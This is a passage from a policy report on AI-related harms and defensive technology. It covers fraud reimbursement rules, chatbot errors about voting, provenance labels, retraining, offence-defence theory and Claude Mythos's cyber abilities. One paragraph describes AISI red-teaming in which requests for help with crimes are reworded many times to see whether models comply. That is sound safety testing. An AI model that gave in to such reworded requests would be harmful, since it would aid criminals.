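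There are good reasons to involve these companies anyway. Vaccine designers and attackers can ask the same questions about how a virus makes people ill, so the companies restrict what their public models will answer about biology. The lab needs an exemption to do its work, and only the companies can grant one. It is also fair for companies that add to a risk to help pay for the defence.

But relying on donors could give the lab a conflict of interest. If its scientists found that one donor's model gave an amateur real help with dangerous work, they would have to report this about a company that supplies their main tools and could decide not to renew them. The government hasn't published terms saying whether the lab may publish such a finding, who owns what it discovers with donated models, or whether a company can withdraw early. The government could reduce this conflict by leaving model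 testing to the AI Security Institute, which has its own public budget, and by requiring the lab to pass on any worrying findings. A compulsory levy on AI companies would go further, because no company could use its contribution as leverage.

Access could also end for reasons that neither the lab nor the companies control. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which were unavailable for 19 days. In an outbreak that doubles every four days, infections would grow about 27-fold in that time. When the British government announced the lab, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The British company Basecamp Research will provide its biology models, and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company, may provide access to Gemini. The lab could also keep a capable open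 model on its own computers and practise running its most urgent work without outside suppliers.

The lab has no results yet. Before the lab opens, the government could establish a baseline by adding harmless marked samples to the existing surveillance system without warning and counting the days until somebody reports them. Repeating this every year would show whether the lab had made detection faster, and how much of the gain disappeared when the donated models were switched off.

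## What can governments do about fraud, misleading information and job losses?

Most of the harm AI does in daily life comes from ordinary use. A criminal buys the same voice software as an audiobook publisher, a voter asks a chatbot when to register, and an employer finds that it needs fewer junior staff. No single fix removes these harms, so governments mostly work on the institutions around the technology, such as banks, phone networks, election offices and job centres. Many of their policies are older than generative AI, so researchers have had time to find out whether some of them work.

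### Fraud and impersonation

The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its figures for 2025. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* reports that 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, out of about a million. Losses in these complaints made up roughly 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to internet crime. The average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

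The FBI said the AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims can only report AI if they notice it, and the most convincing cloned voices go unnoticed. Some of the reported frauds would also have succeeded without AI. The $893 million therefore roughly reflects how often victims recognise AI in a fraud, but it is a poor measure of how much fraud AI has added.

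#### Making banks pay

Britain has the best-tested response. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster persuades someone to send money from their own account. Repayment used to depend on a voluntary code, but since October 2024 payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims, with liability shared between the sending and receiving firms (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026). Each firm normally pays half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. The receiving firm's share matters because that firm provided the account used by the fraudster or an accomplice, and previously had little financial reason to look closely at who was using it.

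The rule seems to prevent fraud as well as compensate victims. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* estimates that losses over Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The PSR, the payments regulator that commissioned the evaluation, also reports that there were nearly 35,000 fewer scams and that the firms with the most fraud beforehand improved most. One would expect this pattern if liability was changing how firms behave.

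The regulator found no evidence that compulsory repayment had led firms to leave the market or made customers significantly less careful, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026). In the first 18 months, firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had taken too little care, and returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases the rule covers (PSR (2026)).

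But nearly a third of the 438,300 claims fell outside the rule. The rule covers only transfers between British accounts, so fraudsters can tell victims to send money abroad instead, and some of the £73 million may have moved to other kinds of payment. The evaluation also doesn't separate scams that used AI from other scams. Its results are still relevant to AI scams, because a bank that must repay the retired teacher has the same reason to stop her transfer whether the voice on the phone was cloned or real.

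To stop fraudulent payments, banks can check that the payee name a customer typed matches the account. British law now also lets them hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours while they investigate.

#### Phone companies and detectors

Governments can make it harder for fraudsters to pose as trusted organisations. Large American phone companies must digitally sign internet-based calls, so that the company at the other end can check whether the caller has a right to the number on the screen. This makes it harder to imitate a bank's number, but doesn't stop criminals who call from their own numbers. Governments can also make their own messages easier to recognise. Singapore's agencies have sent nearly all their texts under the single name "gov.sg" since 2024. In 2025, the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, recorded $797.9 million in losses to people posing as government officials, so the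 possible savings are large.

Singapore also makes phone companies pay in some cases. Under a framework that took effect in December 2024, a bank or phone company that neglects certain duties, such as filtering scam texts, has to cover the victim's loss. However, the framework only applies to phishing, where victims enter their details on a fake website and the thief makes the payment. It does not cover victims who authorised the payment themselves.

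AI can help detect fraud, but it is better suited to spotting fraudulent payments than faked voices. A bank has years of payment records and usually learns later which payments were fraudulent, so it can keep retraining its model. The US Treasury credited machine learning with recovering $1 billion of cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year, although that total doesn't show how much its staff would have recovered anyway. Voice detectors have to identify fakes made with software that wasn't represented in their training data. When Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that had circulated in 2024, the audio detectors scored about 48% lower than on older test sets.

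Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if fraud is rare. Suppose 1 call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary calls. In a million calls, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags about 10,000, so fewer than 1 warning in 100 is right. If a bank instead uses the same detector only on calls just before a large payment to a new account, and 1 in 50 of those calls uses a cloned voice, about two thirds of the warnings are right. Governments that pay for detectors should therefore ask where people will use them.

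### Misleading information

Voting rules are a good subject for testing chatbots because a registration deadline is either right or wrong. Before the American midterm elections, Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). In October, about 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*).

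Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared this interface with the website and found similar results.

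Other tests gave very different error rates. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong up to 48% of the time. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI early in the year, down from 8.2% and 6.9% a few months before. The tests differed in products, questions and dates, so a single error rate for chatbots in general would mean little. Accurate answers can also be incomplete. When States United asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out candidates 89% of the time.

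Chatbots can make errors about deadlines without leaving people worse informed about politics. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes randomised trials in which 2,858 people researched issues such as immigration and vaccines with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones, to almost exactly the same extent, even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be persuasive. The trials used short sessions in one country, and newer models may behave differently.

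#### Official answers

The obvious way to handle questions about voting rules is to send people to the office that sets the rules. Chatbots already do this when they have no alternative. ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88% of its answers about the nearest polling place, because it couldn't know the voter's address, but in only 34% of its answers to other questions. Election offices could publish deadlines and candidate lists in one standard format that chatbots can look up, and test the chatbots every month during a campaign.

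Companies can undo such arrangements at short notice. In February 2026, during the States United test, Google replaced many of its written election answers with lists of links. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but the change removed the text that had directed voters to the official site.

#### Labels and provenance

A label shows viewers that AI made an image or recording. A provenance record is a signed history that a camera or AI tool attaches to a file, so that software can later check where the file came from and whether anyone has altered it. China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form.

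These rules depend on platforms telling users when a file is AI-generated. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight social platforms, and only one told users that the video was artificial. People who want to deceive can also remove the record or use a tool that never adds one.

Even when labels do appear, they can mislead. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in Britain and America, labelling some as AI-generated. The label made people less willing to believe a headline, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. Knowing who made something is useful when someone fakes the prime minister's voice, but it is a poor guide to whether a news story is accurate.

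#### Community Notes

Buterin's favourite information defence, Community Notes, deals with accuracy directly. Its algorithm models each user's rating of a proposed correction, or note, as

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note seems to raters in general. The last term measures how well the note fits the rater's viewpoint. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, and they often resemble left–right politics. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its good ratings and *i*ₙ stays low. X generally shows a note once *i*ₙ reaches about 0.4.

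Community notes reduce the spread of the posts they're attached to, but they take time to appear. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues reported in 2025 that a note cut later reposts by 46%. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only about 12%, because much of the spread happened before the note appeared. More than 90% of proposed notes never appear, according to the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas. If a government wrote the notes itself, they would lose the independence that makes people trust them. It could instead require other platforms to publish the code and data behind their notes, as X does, and pay researchers to look for ways to make corrections faster.

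### Censorship and surveillance

Defences against false information and fraud usually require someone to decide what is false or suspicious, and a government can use that power against its critics. In 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published records showing that British units set up to counter disinformation had also logged members of parliament and academics criticising pandemic policy. AI makes such monitoring cheaper. Bengio and colleagues warn that systems which help a government analyse vast amounts of data could also enable surveillance and social control.

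Fraud detection can also harm innocent people. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits, and the software it used to select claims for checks took nationality into account. Many families had to repay sums they couldn't afford. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

People who favour these defences reply that most of them don't require the state to rule on what is true. Publishing a registration deadline doesn't stop anyone from speaking. A provenance record describes a file's origin and leaves viewers to judge its content, and volunteers decide which notes appear on X. Under the reimbursement rule, banks examine payments they already process.

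The reply is convincing for official answers but only partly convincing for the rest. If platforms started hiding footage without a provenance record, someone who filmed police violence might have to choose between being ignored and being identified. A law could protect them by letting people leave their names out of the record. Banks that fear liability will also delay some legitimate payments, so customers need a quick way to appeal. Official requests to remove lawful speech are a problem whatever technology prompted them. Publishing every such request and letting a court review it would at least make abuse visible.

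### Jobs

Job losses are harder to measure than fraud or wrong answers, because employers rarely record why they didn't hire someone. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used American payroll records in 2025 to estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. The Yale Budget Lab looked at the whole American labour market that autumn and found no discernible disruption. Both findings can be right, since young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. The two studies also cover a period when AI models were much weaker than today's.

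#### Forecasting

Governments could use good forecasts to decide which workers to help first, but the record of such forecasts is discouraging. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Three years later, economists writing for the OECD looked at the separate tasks within each job and put the figure at 9%. The British government is spending £10 million a year on research into AI and jobs, or about 30p for each person in work. That could pay for frequent surveys of employers and for linking tax records to data on AI use. These would track changes as they happen and would be more dependable than another estimate of how many jobs might disappear by 2035.

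#### Retraining

Retraining is the most popular response to job losses, and its results are mixed. In a large American experiment, Mathematica, a research firm, randomly assigned job seekers to different levels of help. Those who got one-to-one help from staff earned more over the next 30 months than those who got only basic services. Offering funding for training as well made no clear difference to earnings in that period.

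Thirty months may be too short to judge retraining, because people who are training aren't earning. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, comparing those whose cases went to lenient officials with those whose cases went to strict ones. Workers approved for retraining and extended benefits earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the tenth year they were no longer earning more than the others.

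Some programmes do much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of courses that train people for specific industries where employers need staff. Participants earned 14% to 39% more in the year after training. These programmes select applicants carefully, so a government that opened them to everyone should expect smaller gains. They also rely on someone knowing which jobs will last, which is hard to predict. For example, a course in basic programming looked like a safe choice in 2021 but looks less safe now.

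#### Income support

Support for lost income doesn't depend on such predictions. Unemployment benefit gives people time to look for work, but ends when they find it. Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at a lower wage. An American scheme for workers aged 50 and over paid half the difference between the old and new wages for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. A clerk who went from $50,000 a year to $42,000 would have received $4,000 a year.

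Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit for wage insurance. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the researchers estimated that the scheme paid for itself through taxes and lower benefit payments. The study is strong evidence that wage insurance works when laid-off workers can find another job, even a worse one. The scheme offers little help if AI reduces the number of such jobs across the economy, or to young people who haven't yet been hired and so have no old wage to insure.

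### The AI Security Institute's research

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team that studies how people use AI and advises the British government on the risks. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* names four priorities: fraud and crime, emotional dependence on AI companions, excessive reliance on AI in critical services, and instability caused by AI agents in financial markets. The team maps where people use AI, assesses who is vulnerable, builds monitoring systems and tests possible remedies. It wants to monitor a longer list of risks, which includes the information ecosystem and the labour market.

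The institute works with the Home Office and police to identify where AI gives criminals much more help than the internet already does. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes one test in which researchers wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them many times and recorded how often models gave a substantial answer. Developers can use the results to train models to refuse. The early tests covered only single text requests, so they didn't measure cloned voices or long conversations, both of which matter for fraud.

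The institute also funds outside researchers. It received more than 300 applications for its first round of resilience grants and funded 20, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. One project at the Alan Turing Institute examines how AI-generated disinformation after an attack could lead to public disorder. Others develop AI risk training for union workers or study how automation affects operators' skills. Grants of up to £200,000 suit this kind of early research, but they are too small to pay for a retraining trial or a national test of fraud warnings. A department with a larger budget will have to test any promising remedies the projects find.

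### Measuring where a country is weak

A finance minister choosing between fraud teams, election websites and job centres needs a way to compare them. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how well a country could withstand AI-related risks. Tests of AI models measure what they can do, but the same model may do far more damage in a country with outdated computers and few security staff.

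The framework sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what a country can use during and just after a shock, such as emergency teams and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies that reduce the risk, such as security standards and training.

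To build an indicator, researchers define what they want to know, then choose something measurable that stands in for it. For the supply of cyber security professionals, Gandhi and colleagues suggest counting a country's users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These users are easy to count, but the measure is imprecise because most programmers aren't security specialists. Data for indicators can come from official statistics, existing international indices, or questionnaires for experts and local officials.

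The first version covers cyber, chemical and biological attacks, and Gandhi and colleagues want others to extend it. The table shows how it might apply to the harms discussed here.

| Harm | Vulnerability | Coping capacity | Adaptive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud | Share of customers whose details have leaked | Hours until a bank freezes a stolen payment | Whether banks and phone companies are liable for losses |
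| Wrong voting information | Share of voters who rely on chatbots | Hours until chatbots correct a reported error | Official data in a format that chatbots can use |
| Job losses | Share of workers in highly exposed jobs | Share of lost income that benefits replace | Places on training courses with proven results |

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia with public data. They found possible gaps in medical stockpiles, in checks on purchases of dangerous chemical and biological materials, and in the government's own cyber security. A country could use such a list to direct money to neglected areas, including ones with no obvious connection to AI. They didn't give Australia an overall score because they had no agreed standard or comparable figures from other countries to show whether its performance was good enough. They also had trouble finding current data, and nobody yet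 knows how much weight each indicator deserves.

A low score also doesn't show what extra money would achieve. Suppose a country scores badly on retraining and moderately well on freezing stolen payments. If spending £10 million on retraining would raise earnings by £5 million, while spending it on faster freezing would prevent £30 million of fraud, the money should go to the banks' fraud desks even though they scored better. The minister can use the indicators to decide where to look, but needs evaluations like those of Britain's reimbursement rule and America's wage insurance to estimate the returns.

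## Can anyone tell in advance whether a technology favours defence?

Evaluations of that kind come after somebody has paid for a programme. A government that wants to speed up defensive technology has to judge earlier, perhaps with only a research proposal to go on, whether the result will help defenders more than attackers. The answer is obvious for an air filter but not for software that finds security flaws, which a thief and a bank's engineer can both use.

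The offence–defence balance is how easily attackers can do harm compared with how easily defenders can prevent it, for a given technology and level of spending. The idea comes from military studies, where critics have complained that it has no agreed definition and can't be measured. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann respond by defining it as the ratio of what an attacker must spend to take territory to what the defender has spent on holding it. If an army needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1.

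Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border does little good, because an army can walk round it. Finishing the wall doubles the cost but far more than doubles the protection. They also stress that the balance depends on the kind of attack and on who the opponents are. The same AI model could therefore give a large bank an advantage over forgers but give hackers an advantage over a small clinic.

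### Why better tools can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that in many conflicts, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, when both sides have searched only a little of a program's code, they will mostly have found different flaws, so the attacker knows of many that the defender doesn't. Once both have searched nearly all of it, the attacker knows of few flaws that the defender has missed.

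Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attacker and defender have equally good tools, and each independently finds any given flaw with probability *q*. The defender searches first and repairs a share *r* of what it finds. The attacker then finds 100*q* flaws on average, but the defender has already repaired a fraction *qr* of them, which leaves

100*q*(1 − *qr*)

usable flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's own formula gives the same result for equal investments if the defender repairs everything (*r* = 1).

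| Chance of finding each flaw (*q*) | Usable flaws if defenders repair 90% | Usable flaws if defenders repair 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.4 | 18.0 |
| 0.56 | 27.8 | 40.3 |
| 0.8 | 22.4 | 48.0 |
| 0.99 | 10.8 | 50.0 |

If defenders repair 90% of the flaws they find, the attacker's total peaks near 28 and then falls to about 11. If they repair 50%, it rises to 50 without falling. The peak comes at *q* = 1/(2*r*), so better tools can only start to help defenders who repair more than half of what they find. Even with 90% repaired, defenders who started at *q* = 0.2 are worse off until both sides can find more than 91% of the flaws. A government could therefore pay for better search tools and see security decline for years before it improved.

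But if defenders get the better tool first, and find 90% of the flaws while attackers still find 20%, only 3.8 usable flaws remain. Once attackers have the tool too, the number goes back up to about 17.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

The calculation assumes that the two sides search independently, that nobody adds new flaws, that the defender always goes first, that all flaws are equally useful and that *r* is the same for everyone.

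It looks doubtful that people search for bugs independently now that many use the same AI models. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a developer who receives security reports about the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Different people were also finding the same bug every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before. In May, Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reported a similar complaint from the creator of Linux, and quoted new kernel documentation according to which several researchers often find such bugs on the same day.

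As Garfinkel and Dafoe expected, overlap between the flaws each side finds helps defenders, because they can repair flaws the attacker would also find. If both sides found the same flaws, the attacker would be left with 100*q*(1 − *r*) usable flaws. At *q* = 0.56 and *r* = 0.9, that is 5.6 instead of 28. But if two researchers find a bug on the same day, a criminal with the same tool might find it that day too. The defender would then have less time to repair it, so *r*, the share repaired before an attack, may fall.

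New flaws are a bigger problem for the theory. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models an organisation whose developers keep adding flaws and whose repair team has limited capacity. If the team can repair 20 flaws a month and a new tool raises the real flaws it receives from 10 to 30 a month, the backlog grows by 10 every month. Staff also get worse at spotting urgent flaws, and a break-in at one computer can spread to others with unrepaired flaws.

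Faghani simulated a network with a few heavily connected hubs, in which AI had made discovery eight times faster. Doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, weakening the links between computers by 60% gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. Faghani suggests in the paper's summary that weakening links can work better than faster repair on such networks, but it did much worse in this test. The inputs are illustrative, so the ranking could differ in a real company.

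Defenders are sometimes limited by how fast they find flaws rather than how fast they repair them. In the mathematical model of *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), defenders keep exploitation under control only if they both discover and patch flaws faster than attacker activity grows. In one example, AI speeds up patching so much that discovery becomes the limit, and the number of exploits grows without bound. With a fixed budget, the best policy is to balance discovery and patching. A government that responds to today's backlog by funding only repairs may therefore have to fund discovery later.

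The share of flaws repaired also varies widely between organisations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a government survey in which only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. If one firm installs 90% of repairs and another installs 50%, near-perfect search tools leave the first with about 11 usable flaws and the second with 50. Murphy and Stone add that many firms with neglected security have been safe because skilled criminals were scarce and had better targets. AI could remove that protection by making each attack cheaper, before these firms have spent anything on defence.

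#### When defence never catches up

Some contests never shift in the defender's favour, however much both sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that shoots down incoming missiles. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target, then on average two out of 10 missiles get through, or 20 out of 100. More spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because interceptors start to get in each other's way if the ship fires too many at once.

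Defence catches up when the defender can cover every route of attack and doing so stops nearly every attempt. Software might meet this condition. After Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox, the browser's technology chief, Bobby Holley, called them "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Firefox is close to the best case for defence, since Mozilla can repair its own code. But Mozilla also keeps adding features, so it would still have to look for new flaws after finding all of today's.

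### What Claude Mythos changed

Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, lets us compare the theory with a real jump in ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June, gathered the public evidence and separated two skills that an attack needs. The first is discovering a vulnerability, which means finding a weakness in a program, and the second is developing an exploit, which means working out how to use that weakness, for instance to run an attacker's code.

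The gain in exploitation was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests into one index and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

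It was hard to tell how much of the increase in discovered vulnerabilities came from Mythos Preview and how much from the money spent on searching. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's credits for partners probably also led to much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

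Greater skill at writing exploits can raise both the number of attacks and the share of flaws that defenders repair. It lets attackers turn more of the flaws they find into working attacks, but a working exploit also proves to defenders that a reported flaw is real. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovering flaws probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter, both of which save maintainers' scarce time.

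Nobody could have inferred the net effect from the test scores. Only one test in the index was explicitly about defence, and it measured whether models could write rules to detect intruders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends that developers assess both offensive and defensive abilities before deciding who gets access, though it notes that these overlap heavily.

Whether a technology favours defence depends on who can adopt it as well as on what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the lack of standard quality checks for AI tools makes it hard for defenders to use them in critical sectors. A criminal can try a tool without such checks, but an electricity company first needs to know that it won't cause a power cut.

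### A biological example

In 2023 Nicole Thadani, Sarah Gurev and colleagues described EVEscape, an AI model that predicts which mutations would help a virus evade human antibodies. Using only information from before the Covid-19 pandemic, it predicted many of the mutations that later spread. Vaccine developers can use such forecasts to test their products against future variants, and health agencies can use them to decide which new variants to worry about. In principle, the same forecasts could also help someone who wanted to make a virus harder to stop.

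Published forecasts give attackers and defenders the same knowledge, but the two need different things to act on it. An attacker would need considerable laboratory skill and equipment, and changing one feature of a virus often harms another. A defender needs factories, trials and regulatory approval, all of which take time. Whether publishing the forecasts helps defenders more than attackers depends on which of these obstacles AI removes first.

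Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future research, and their result about software doesn't easily carry over to them. A program has a limited number of flaws, so a defender might find them all, but a virus can vary in far more ways than anyone could make vaccines for. Defences that work whatever the variant, such as cleaning the air, come closer to covering every route of attack.

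### Hard to foresee early, hard to change late

Predictions about military technology have often been wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe recall that most analysts before the First World War failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire favoured defence. They think it is easier to foresee the effects of having more of something familiar, such as more discovered software flaws, than those of a new kind of weapon. People work out tactics for a new weapon by trial and error, and nobody can know the results beforehand.

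Waiting for the results can make a technology harder to change. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people could still change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, many people depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Sandberg writes that the people affected are rarely aware of a technology when they could influence it most. A technology that arrives early can attract most of the investment, set the standards that later products must follow and shape the laws that regulate it.

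The programming language C, which dates from the early 1970s, is a good example. It lets programs read and write memory without automatic safety checks, which made it fast on the computers of the time. Its designers could easily have added checks, but they had little reason to expect billions of connected machines and a criminal industry that attacks them. Much of the world's basic software now contains C code, and rewriting it safely is a huge project.

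The dilemma is a serious problem for differential technology development. Sandbrink and colleagues' approach requires people to foresee a technology's effects while they can still change when it arrives, but often they can foresee the effects only after it is too late to change the timing.

Some technologies are exceptions because their purpose makes the harm obvious. Sandberg notes that governments agreed in 1995 to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. General-purpose AI has no single purpose to judge, so early bans and early subsidies are both more likely to target the wrong technologies.

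Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct. A funder could do this by paying in stages, continuing to fund a second approach, and deciding at the start which results would end the programme. For example, a grant for a tool that finds software flaws might continue only if maintainers fix most of the flaws a trial version reports.

### When rivals can't tell defence from attack

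Even a project that protects people at home can alarm a foreign government. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state tries to make itself safer, another feels threatened and arms itself, and both may end up less safe.

In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that the danger grows when states can't tell civilian from military uses of a technology. Telling them apart is hard partly because the same chip can train a medical model or help to design a missile. Kot thinks the difficulty also depends on how far a government controls its companies and how closely civilian and military industry work together. From the 1990s, the United States generally allowed China to buy dual-use goods for civilian purposes, but it moved towards restrictions on the whole country as American officials found it harder to tell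 who would use the goods. Kot cautions that this single case can't show that the same thing happens between other rivals.

Bego (2026), in a research paper for the think tank Chatham House on military and dual-use AI investment, describes a similar loss of trust. China expects private companies to help modernise its army under a policy of "civil–military fusion". Policymakers in Washington often cite this policy as a reason for export controls, because it makes virtually all Chinese technology look dual-use. Bego expects other countries' products to attract the same suspicion as their AI companies move closer to the armed forces. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and Google limited its involvement. By 2026 several large American technology companies were openly taking part.

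Bego writes about military and commercial investment, so this is only indirect evidence about civil defence programmes. But some of those programmes would be hard for an outsider to classify. The US Department of War helps to run the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which collects unrepaired software flaws. A foreign intelligence service can't see whether all of them go to the people who will fix them, and it has reason to wonder. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear site, which Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute to the United States and Israel, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows.

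A plan for protection can also become a plan for new weapons through a few steps that each seem reasonable. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, worry that AI will help enemies get round American defences. They recommend a large effort to find out what threats AI could create, since nobody can know without trying. To keep deterrence credible, they then suggest preparing many different means of attack, and admit that this "could invite a destabilizing arms race". They also cite the close ties between Chinese AI companies and the army when they call for closer American ones, and Chinese planners could use American ties to argue for the same thing.

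In theory, stronger defences can leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because small arsenals are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when the balance between offence and defence is intermediate, because they need large arsenals to deter attacks and any war is long and costly. This matters for missiles and armies, but much less for a hospital, which isn't going to attack the criminals who threaten it.

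### Choosing projects that are more reliably defensive

A funder can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing projects whose value doesn't depend on a precise forecast, such as those that protect against many threats at once. Air filters do this, and so do offline copies of data, which help after an attack, a fire or an employee's mistake.

A technology is also more likely to favour defence if attackers can't use it. A fraudster can't use a payment delay to empty someone's account, but could use a stolen tool for finding software flaws to cause harm. The table rates several projects on these questions. The ratings are judgements based on how each project works.

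| Project | Does it work against unforeseen threats? | Use to an attacker | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air filters in schools | Yes, if they are airborne | None | Maintenance |
| Offline backups | Yes, if they destroy or lock data | Almost none | Regular practice in restoring the data |
| Delays on unusual payments | Yes, including scams without AI | None | A quick appeal for honest customers |
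| Automatic repair of software | Only for flaws it can find | Some, since a repair can reveal the flaw | Maintainers who accept repairs and users who install them |
| Flaw-finding tools | Only for flaws they can find | High | Enough people or machines to make repairs |
| Forecasts of virus mutations | Partly, for viruses similar to known ones | Potentially high | Vaccine makers and health agencies that act on them |

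A technology that is useless for attack can still threaten an armed rival. A missile shield, for example, might let its owner strike first without fearing retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such shields by treaty in 1972 for this reason. Air filters and backups pose little risk of this kind, and a government can reduce suspicion further by putting a civilian agency in charge, publishing the designs and letting other countries use them.

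If a funder chose only the top half of the table, hospitals would still run software full of flaws. The riskier tools can be worth paying for when the same grant covers repairs and limits who gets the tool until the repairs are in place. A funder could also pay an independent team to try to misuse the prototype before releasing the next instalment of the grant. If the team gets more out of the prototype than the defenders in the trial do, the funder can redesign the project or stop it while that is still cheap.

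## Should defence take priority over faster AI progress in general?

Even a well-designed defensive project is the wrong thing to fund if the same money and effort would do more good by speeding up AI as a whole. The investor Marc Andreessen argues for general acceleration in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), the essay that prompted Buterin to write about d/acc. Andreessen believes technology is the only lasting source of economic growth, and he lists "risk management" and "trust and safety" among the names of a campaign against technology. His venture capital firm invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the answer.

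### The cost of delay

Andreessen expects AI to prevent many deaths, including from car crashes and pandemics. He concludes that any slowdown in AI will lead to deaths by delaying these benefits, and he calls such preventable deaths "a form of murder".

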